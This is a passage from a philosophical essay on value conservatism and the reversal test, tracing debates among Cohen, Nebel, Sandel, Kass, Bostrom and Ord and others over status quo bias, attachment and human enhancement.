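A value conservative who has x will prefer x to y, but would have preferred y to x if y had been the existing thing. This looks inconsistent. Nebel replies that a preference can be relative to a reference point, an idea the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used to describe status quo bias. If "x ≻ₓ y" means "x is preferred to y when x is the status quo", then x ≻ₓ y and y ≻ᵧ x are compatible, because nobody holds both at once. If x and y are each worth 10 and existing adds 3, both preferences follow from the single rule of preferring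 whichever is worth more.

This may seem to make it too easy to be satisfied with bad circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen describes dominated housewives whose preferences have adapted to their situation. Nebel answers that domination gives a woman reasons to want to escape it, however used to it she is. The status quo can give someone enough reason to prefer one good thing to another, but it doesn't make bad circumstances good.

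Bader raises a harder problem about what happens after a change. Suppose a town has a theater worth 10 and could replace it with one worth 12 or one worth 14, and that any existing theater has an additional particular value of 3. The town should build the best one, since a gain of 4 is more than 3, but it shouldn't replace the old theater with the middling one. If it builds the middling one by mistake, though, replacing that with the best would gain only 2, so the town should then keep the middling one. The townspeople should also dread losing the old theater beforehand but be glad of the exchange once the new one opens, because the new one then has particular value too.

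Some changes of attitude like this are familiar. Parents who would have been wise to wait a few years before having a child are still glad to have the child they have. It seems wrong, though, that the new theater gains its full protection on opening night. A value conservative could avoid this by letting the protection grow with time, but then it would depend on more than the theater's existence.

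Nebel also describes a defense by the economist Michael Mandler for cases where a person can't rank the options. Suppose a teacher can't say whether teaching or playing the cello for a living would be better. A small cut in teaching pay wouldn't make the cello the better choice, so the two aren't equally good. The teacher could leave teaching for the cello, then leave the cello for a teaching job at slightly lower pay. The teacher considers neither move a change for the worse, but ends up with a worse job than the original. A rule of leaving the status quo only for something at least as good prevents this by ruling out the first move.

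This defense requires only that the options be hard to compare, not that switching destroy anything valuable. Mandler's rule is a reasonable way to avoid a series of switches that leaves someone worse off, but it is not irrational to choose another. The teacher could instead take up the cello and then refuse any job worse than one already given up.

### David and Eve

Pugh and colleagues doubt that Cohen's examples are persuasive because the things in them already exist. They imagine that Michelangelo carved his David from a unique material, and later realized that he could destroy David and reuse the material to make an even more beautiful Eve. Most of us would want him to leave David alone. Now suppose there was enough material for both, and he has just finished Eve when he thinks of a still better sculpture that would require destroying her. Destroying Eve seems much less objectionable.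 Both sculptures exist, but David has been admired for centuries. Pugh and colleagues conclude that our shared history with a thing usually matters more than its mere existence.

The comparison isn't perfect, since we may feel that artists can do as they like with work they have just finished. More of us would object if a museum director destroyed Eve the next morning to make room for a slightly better statue. But we would probably still object less than if the director destroyed David, and Cohen's account of particular value doesn't explain why.

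If history is what matters, consequentialists can reply to Cohen by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value, as Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*. If David is worth 100 for its beauty and 30 for its history, and Eve would be worth 110, then destroying David to make Eve loses 20. Eve would therefore not be a better replacement, and we can explain why David should stay without appealing to a special bias. Sass thinks many of Cohen's cases work like this, but also that we may have more reason to preserve historic things than the amount of their value would suggest. A value conservative could explain this additional reason as respect for our heritage, or as part of being a virtuous person.

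This reply changes the question, since on the consequentialist account we keep a thing because its replacement would be worse once we count everything. Cohen set out to show that we can reasonably keep it even when the replacement would be better. The consequentialist account still justifies many status quo preferences, but mainly for old things. It also leaves room for dispute, because Eve would acquire a history too if she stood for long enough.

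### Three versions of the view

Nebel himself later found problems with Cohen's principle in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021). The principle implies that we have reason to preserve sandcastles for as long as possible, and to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly more pleasant one is available. Another problem arises when a valuable thing has already been changed. Suppose All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that we could reverse all this the next day. Cohen would surely want to, but if the new All Souls has any value, his principle favors keeping it and gives no reason to bring back the old one.

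On a second version, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we actually value. We can be attached only to what we are acquainted with, which rules out a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This version handles the record label well, because nobody is attached to it. But it gives no reason to save a great painting that nobody appreciates, or a wilderness nobody has seen.

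Nebel himself proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing worth caring about when its continued existence is good for *it*. This works well for people. A man's death is bad for him, and the birth of a happier stranger doesn't make up for it. The stranger also doesn't have an equal claim in advance, because many philosophers hold that never being born is not worse for anyone. The proposal is less convincing for All Souls. Nebel thinks destroying a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, but he knows many readers will doubt this.

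Quigley's view in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) is closer to Scheffler's. We become attached to the things around us by investing time and attention in them, and breaking the attachment hurts. That pain is a reason to keep a particular house or eraser, even one with no special value. Attachment can outlast its object, so it also explains why we want to restore what we have recently lost, and why that wish fades.

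Quigley accepts that attachment can also favor something that doesn't exist yet. If someone has spent years designing a dream home, it would be better to build them that house than a different, slightly better one. So attachment usually favors the status quo, but only because we usually know existing things best. People can also be attached to something unjust, such as a bad law. Quigley thinks losing it still harms them, though justice may require the loss.

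If the pain of breaking attachments were the only reason to keep things, a pill that dissolved our attachments would remove that reason. Quigley therefore adds that the tendency to form attachments is itself worth having. People who are always ready to replace what they have with something better, whether a marriage or a piece of furniture, are unlikely to be content, so it is good to accept some things as given. On this account, value conservatism is consistent with maximizing value, because the total includes both the harm of breaking attachments and the benefits of contentment.

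Quigley also discusses O'Brien's attempt to isolate the value of existence. O'Brien compares two histories of the universe. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed today. In the other, the same thing comes into existence today and lasts forever. If the second history seems better even though the thing lasts equally long in both, that gives some support to Cohen's original principle. Quigley grants the intuition but doubts that it can explain much. Cohen claimed that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but a person could be indifferent between these histories without seeming insane.

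### Does the view just restate the bias?

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen has turned status quo bias into a theory. Psychologists have shown that people irrationally favor the status quo, so we would expect them to find value conservatism attractive even if it were false. A reader made a similar complaint on Chappell's blog, adding that if Cohen's intuitions come from an unreliable source, it doesn't matter whether he is talking about consequences or moral duties.

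This is a good reason to trust the intuitions less, but a general bias toward the status quo doesn't fit them very well. We don't mind swapping one ten-dollar bill for another, many of us would accept the genie's offer, and we are more protective of David than of Eve. These differences suggest that we are responding to something about the things themselves. But the students who kept their mugs or chocolate bars had owned them only briefly, and a mug has little history or particular value. If people are reluctant to give up even a new mug, they may well be too reluctant to give up an old college. Nebel similarly warns that even if value conservatism is true, the bias may lead us to give it too much weight or to use it as a rationalization.

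The same blog post raises a dilemma about how long the loss lasts. If each replacement carries a one-time penalty of 1,000 units, a parent should exchange a child for one who would be 1,500 units happier. If the loss continues for as long as the original would have existed, a long series of replacements, each slightly happier than the last, could end in utopia and still count as worse than the starting point.

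The second version does seem too strong, and a value conservative should reject it. The first is less troubling than it looks, because its example involves a child, and we have reasons not to kill a child that don't depend on particular value and would remain even if Cohen were wrong. The same is true of a similar case Nebel uses, the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later receives ten more. For a painting or a college, a fixed penalty gives reasonable results. It allows one large improvement but rules out a series of a hundred tiny ones, even if the outcome is the same, because the series would destroy a hundred valuable things instead of one.

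## Do the objections to human enhancement survive the reversal test?

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for the debate over human enhancement. *Bioconservatives* oppose some or all human enhancement. Two of the most prominent are the political philosopher Michael Sandel and the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, who would both object to enhancements even if they were safe and available to everyone.

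### Sandel on mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), an article he expanded into a book in 2007, Sandel looks for what is wrong with choosing a child's traits when the familiar objections don't apply. One of his examples is a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm so that couples could choose the sex of their next child. The method didn't involve discarding embryos. The clinic accepted only couples who already had more children of the other sex, and most of its clients chose girls, so they weren't using it to avoid having daughters. If the practice is still wrong, the reason must be that the parents are choosing their child's sex at all.

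Sandel objects to the "drive to mastery" behind enhancement. We don't choose our children for their qualities, as we partly do our friends, and he thinks this teaches parents humility and what the theologian William May calls "openness to the unbidden". In his view, parents who design a child lose that lesson, even if the child is as free as any other. Sandel accepts medicine, because healing allows a child's natural capacities to flourish. He also accepts education. Following May, he says that parents need both to accept their child and to try to improve the child out of love, and that either kind of love alone is harmful.

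He also predicts harm to society. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Successful people might feel less obliged to share what they have if they no longer thought of their talents as luck.

In *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005), the philosopher Frances Kamm replied that parents may simply want a good result for their child, with no interest in mastery for its own sake. Even if their motive were bad, enhancing the child might still be permissible, just as a vain surgeon may be right to operate. She also doubted that we should honor whatever is natural, since cancer is natural too.

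Kamm's point about motives is strong if Sandel wants to show that enhancement is wrong, but it matters less if he only wants to show that parents who design their children become worse at accepting them. Sandel's prediction about sharing is weaker. A child whose parents bought its talents has done no more to earn them than a child who got them by chance, so both have the same reason to share.

Because Sandel doesn't claim that greater intelligence would be worse, Bostrom and Ord apply the test to how much control parents have over what their children are like, instead of to intelligence. Parents already have some control through their choice of partner, the timing of a pregnancy, the mother's diet and how they raise their children. Anyone who thinks more control would be bad should say whether less would be good. Sandel seems to think it would, and Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may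 therefore pass the test.

Sandel's article supports this reading. Defenders of enhancement often say that it is no different in spirit from hiring tutors or sending children to tennis camp. Sandel agrees, but he takes the similarity as a reason to think less of those practices. He believes that ambitious parents already exercise too much control, so he isn't defending the status quo. That clears him of the suspicion of status quo bias, but he still has to show that what parents lose by choosing their children's traits is worth more than what the children gain.

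### Kass on revulsion

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a 1997 essay against human cloning, Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thought that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included incest and eating human flesh. Few people would drop their objection to either just because they lacked a conclusive argument.

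In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) reply that people's intuitions differ, so we need some other standard to decide whose are right. Intuitions also change. The doctor Raymond Vande Wiele sabotaged a colleague's experimental attempt at in vitro fertilization, and a decade later he was co-director of a clinic that offered it. People would probably get used to enhancement whether or not it was wrong, so neither their disgust now nor their comfort later would settle the question. Revulsion is still a reason to look for an explanation. The damage to families is an easy explanation to find in the case of incest, but Kass has to supply one for enhancement.

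Roache and Savulescu also suggest that Kass objects even to gradual change, which leaves him open to the charge of status quo bias. The remarks they quote don't support this. In the most relevant one, Kass complains that one must now apologize for opinions that nearly everyone held twenty-five years earlier. This doesn't show a bias toward the present, since he prefers the moral opinions of 1972 to those of 1997.

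They offer a more revealing thought experiment, in which an enhancement makes people wiser, humbler and more grateful for what they have been given. Kass and Sandel want to protect these qualities. Roache put a similar case to Sandel, who doubted that it was possible. A bioconservative who rejected the enhancement anyway could say that society might end up with too much humility, but that is no reason to refuse an initial increase if there is too little now.

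The other possible objection is to the method. Kass thinks that when a drug changes us without our doing or understanding anything, we can't experience the change as our own. This objection concerns how a trait comes about, so it would apply at any level of the trait, and the reversal test doesn't address it. It is plausible for a drug that makes an unhappy adult cheerful overnight, but much less plausible for a good memory that someone has had from birth, because nobody acquires their natural memory by doing or understanding anything either.

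### How long should a life be?

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) considers the wish to stop aging and defends the worth of a finite life. He thinks people live well when they keep in mind that their time is limited, and that their closest relationships depend on their being born, growing old, having children who will take their place, and dying. He doesn't rely on the distinction between therapy and enhancement, which Sandel needs in order to make an exception for medicine. He points out that if doctors give growth hormone to very short children until they reach average height, people of the old average height will be short and can ask for it too.

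A life of 150 years would also be finite, so this argument doesn't show that 80 is long enough. People may need to feel the end approaching, but a twenty-year-old with sixty years left seldom does. And if an earlier end helps people focus, perhaps lives should be shorter than they are now.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, came close to asking this in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*. In a passage that Bostrom and Ord quote, the Council wondered whether "we have already gone too far in increasing longevity" if too long a life loses some of its worth. It said it would not favor shorter lives, but did not consider the present average ideal either. It then noted that life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum lifespan had not changed, and dropped the subject.

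These statements are consistent. Suppose the average life lasts 80 years and the best length would be 100. Then 80 is not ideal, 60 would be worse, and 160 might be worse too. But anyone who believes this should want to add twenty years. If the Council opposed even a small extension, it needed to explain why the present length is a local optimum, or why the change itself would do more harm than good. For example, people plan careers and pensions around lives of roughly the present length, but that is a better reason to extend life slowly than not to extend it.

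Pugh and colleagues make a simpler reply to Kass. They see nothing special about a life of seventy years, since for most of history most people lived less than forty. This reply is weaker than it looks, because many of the deaths that lowered the average were of children, and adults who survived could reach seventy in biblical times. Modern medicine has mostly helped more people reach old age, whereas Kass worries about delaying it.

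Another objection to very long lives, from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is that people who didn't age would have too much to lose. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one in ten million chance of death. The expected loss is about two minutes of life for someone with 40 years left, but about 53 minutes for someone with 1,000 years left, which may be more than the film is worth. Agar predicts that such people would become recluses. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, replies that hardly anyone weighs small risks this way, and that longer lives wouldn't make people start. It is also unclear whether they should, since both filmgoers risk the same tiny fraction of the time they have left.

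### The poisoned water supply

People can answer the reversal test in several ways, such as by pointing to transition costs or risk, but their estimates of these may be biased. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised the *double reversal test*, a thought experiment in which people make a change to offset a natural loss, then decide whether to keep the change when the loss ends.

They imagine that a chemical enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover, and with the therapy still working they will be more intelligent than people were before the disaster. The table gives illustrative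 numbers.

| Stage | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison without therapy | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poison with therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| After the poison has gone | 0 | +10 | 110 |

To stay at 100, people would have to add more poison to the water or have brain surgery, which seems absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise to 110, it would also have been good to use the therapy without any poison, because the result is the same.

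The story separates two things people may mean by the status quo, the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Keeping the present level first requires the therapy and later requires the poison. Someone who wants the therapy but refuses the poison therefore does not consistently prefer to keep intelligence at 100.

The story is also meant to address objections that the simple test leaves open. If intelligence rises to 110, schools will have to rewrite their curricula and a cleverer society may invent worse weapons, whatever caused the rise. A person who still thinks it would be wrong to add poison has already weighed these problems. The test doesn't favor every enhancement. Bostrom and Ord think that if people took growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall then disappeared, they might well stop taking it, since nobody gains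 much if everyone is four inches taller.

That example exposes a weakness in the main story, where the therapy is permanent. Suppose instead that it wears off unless people take a pill every year. When the poison disappears, they could stay at 100 just by giving up the pill. That isn't absurd, and an opponent of enhancement would recommend it. So the original story persuades partly through our horror at poisoning people, which is little evidence about whether 110 is better than 100. Many of us would keep taking the pill, but that returns us to the disagreement the test was supposed to resolve.

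The philosopher Christian Weidemann objects that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question about many enhancements, which is how their transition costs compare with their benefits. The test's scenario includes the cost of adapting to higher intelligence, but by the time the poison disappears, society has already paid for the treatment, and years of use have shown that it works. A society that has never used the therapy would still have to pay for it. Outside the scenario, which stipulates that the therapy is safe, that society would also face the risk Clarke raises, that the attempt might backfire.

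Finally, the test compares only outcomes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Sandel can approve of starting the therapy because it is medicine, and of the later rise in intelligence because nobody set out to produce it. He can still object to parents who choose a cleverer child. Kass can likewise distinguish between recovering from a poison and taking a drug that takes us beyond our natural powers. The double reversal test is a problem for either of them only if he also claims that a more intelligent population would be bad.

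### Cohen on envy and artificial flesh

Cohen, the defender of value conservatism, also had doubts about enhancement. According to Pugh and colleagues, he considered whether he would want genetic engineers to eliminate envy, and decided that he would not want to lose all our bad traits, because they belong to "the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish. He also imagined a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, until much of him is artificial. Cohen called this "ghastly", and took our reaction to show that everybody is conservative to some degree.

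Presumably Cohen wouldn't want people to be more envious either. He can explain why he favors the present arrangement by saying that human beings have particular value as they are, and personal value because "they are us". Pugh and colleagues think this improves on the usual appeals to human nature, whose defenders have to explain why the traits evolution happened to give us are precious. Cohen can admit that if we had evolved a different nature, he would be defending that one instead.

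But Cohen's argument protects only what already exists. Parents who choose the genes of a child they have not yet conceived don't replace anybody. To object to their choice, Cohen has to say that the existing thing of value is humanity as a whole, and it is hard to say which changes would destroy that. Making people slightly less envious surely wouldn't, and parents and teachers already try to do that.

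Pugh and colleagues add that some enhancements conserve what we value. They imagine Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting all he had not done. Edward preserves his own life and abilities by taking a drug that will give him thirty more years without aging. They also imagine Charles, whose envy is wrecking his marriage. After therapy fails, he takes a drug that reduces his envy, preserving a marriage that is worth far more to him. Drugs that helped couples stay in love might be justified in the same way.

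Whether an enhancement conserves anything depends on what we want to keep. Edward's drug preserves Edward but ends the pattern of growing old and making way for others that Kass values. Cohen's principle doesn't settle which of these matters more. Pugh and colleagues have a stronger argument in Charles's case, because he and Charlotte both want to keep the marriage.

For enhancements that do more than preserve, they ask whether the change is "organic", meaning it keeps enough continuity with a thing's history. This continuity matters more than speed. A glass tower in the main quad of All Souls would be out of place even if the builders took a century over it. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen for generations, and nobody thinks this has destroyed something worth keeping. They conclude that Cohen's view counts mainly against radical changes, such as a plan to have only girls from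 now on.

The man with artificial parts is a difficult case for them because he changes gradually. They suggest that value conservatives may have some reason to avoid synthetic substitutes, but admit that the idea of organic change needs more work. Few people find an artificial hip ghastly. We may instead be disturbed by the replacement of his brain, and by the suspicion that at some point the man has died and a machine has taken his place.

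Cohen's view seems most persuasive when applied to a particular relationship. Agar worries that a person who became vastly more intelligent would lose interest in an unenhanced partner, or that two enhanced partners would grow apart. Davies thinks Agar exaggerates, since very clever people still enjoy food, travel and sex, and a couple who love music would probably go on loving it. But he accepts that the danger gives many people some reason to refuse enhancement, even if they would be happy with someone else afterward. This reason would carry little weight with someone who had no such attachments or who wanted to become a different sort of person.

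### Partiality to humanity

Most of us think we may save a brother from drowning before saving two strangers. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) ask whether we may similarly favor humanity, and so resist radical changes to human nature simply because it is ours.

One worry is that racists also favor their own kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that being human was a basic reason for special treatment, and pointed out that we would rush to save human beings from a burning building without asking anything more about them. Pugh and colleagues imagine that one room holds a permanently unconscious human and another holds a kindly alien with a mind like ours. They think we should save the alien, which suggests that being a person, with capacities such as self-consciousness, matters most. But if the human is conscious too, it seems permissible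 to choose the human. They explain this by our shared history, in which only our species developed the capacities that make us persons.

Pugh and colleagues develop the idea in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, drawing on Thomas Hurka's defense of partiality to one's compatriots. Hurka holds that a shared history justifies partiality only if it has produced good, so a former SS soldier has no such reason to favor his old comrades. Pugh and colleagues think humanity's science, art and culture are good enough to meet this condition.

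The resulting objection to enhancement is weak, as they acknowledge. It gives way when enhancement is needed to protect persons, for example by making people less likely to use biological weapons. It doesn't count against longer lives, and it allows even an enormous change if it comes in small steps. They compare this to the way overlapping memories and beliefs can connect an old woman to the child she once was, even if she no longer remembers being that child.

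Favoring people is also different from wanting them to stay as they are. A man who would save his mother before a stranger has no reason to hope that her memory never improves. If anything, his partiality is a reason to help her improve it. Similarly, partiality to humanity may justify refusing to let a superior species replace us, but it is a poor reason to deny humans something that would make their lives better.
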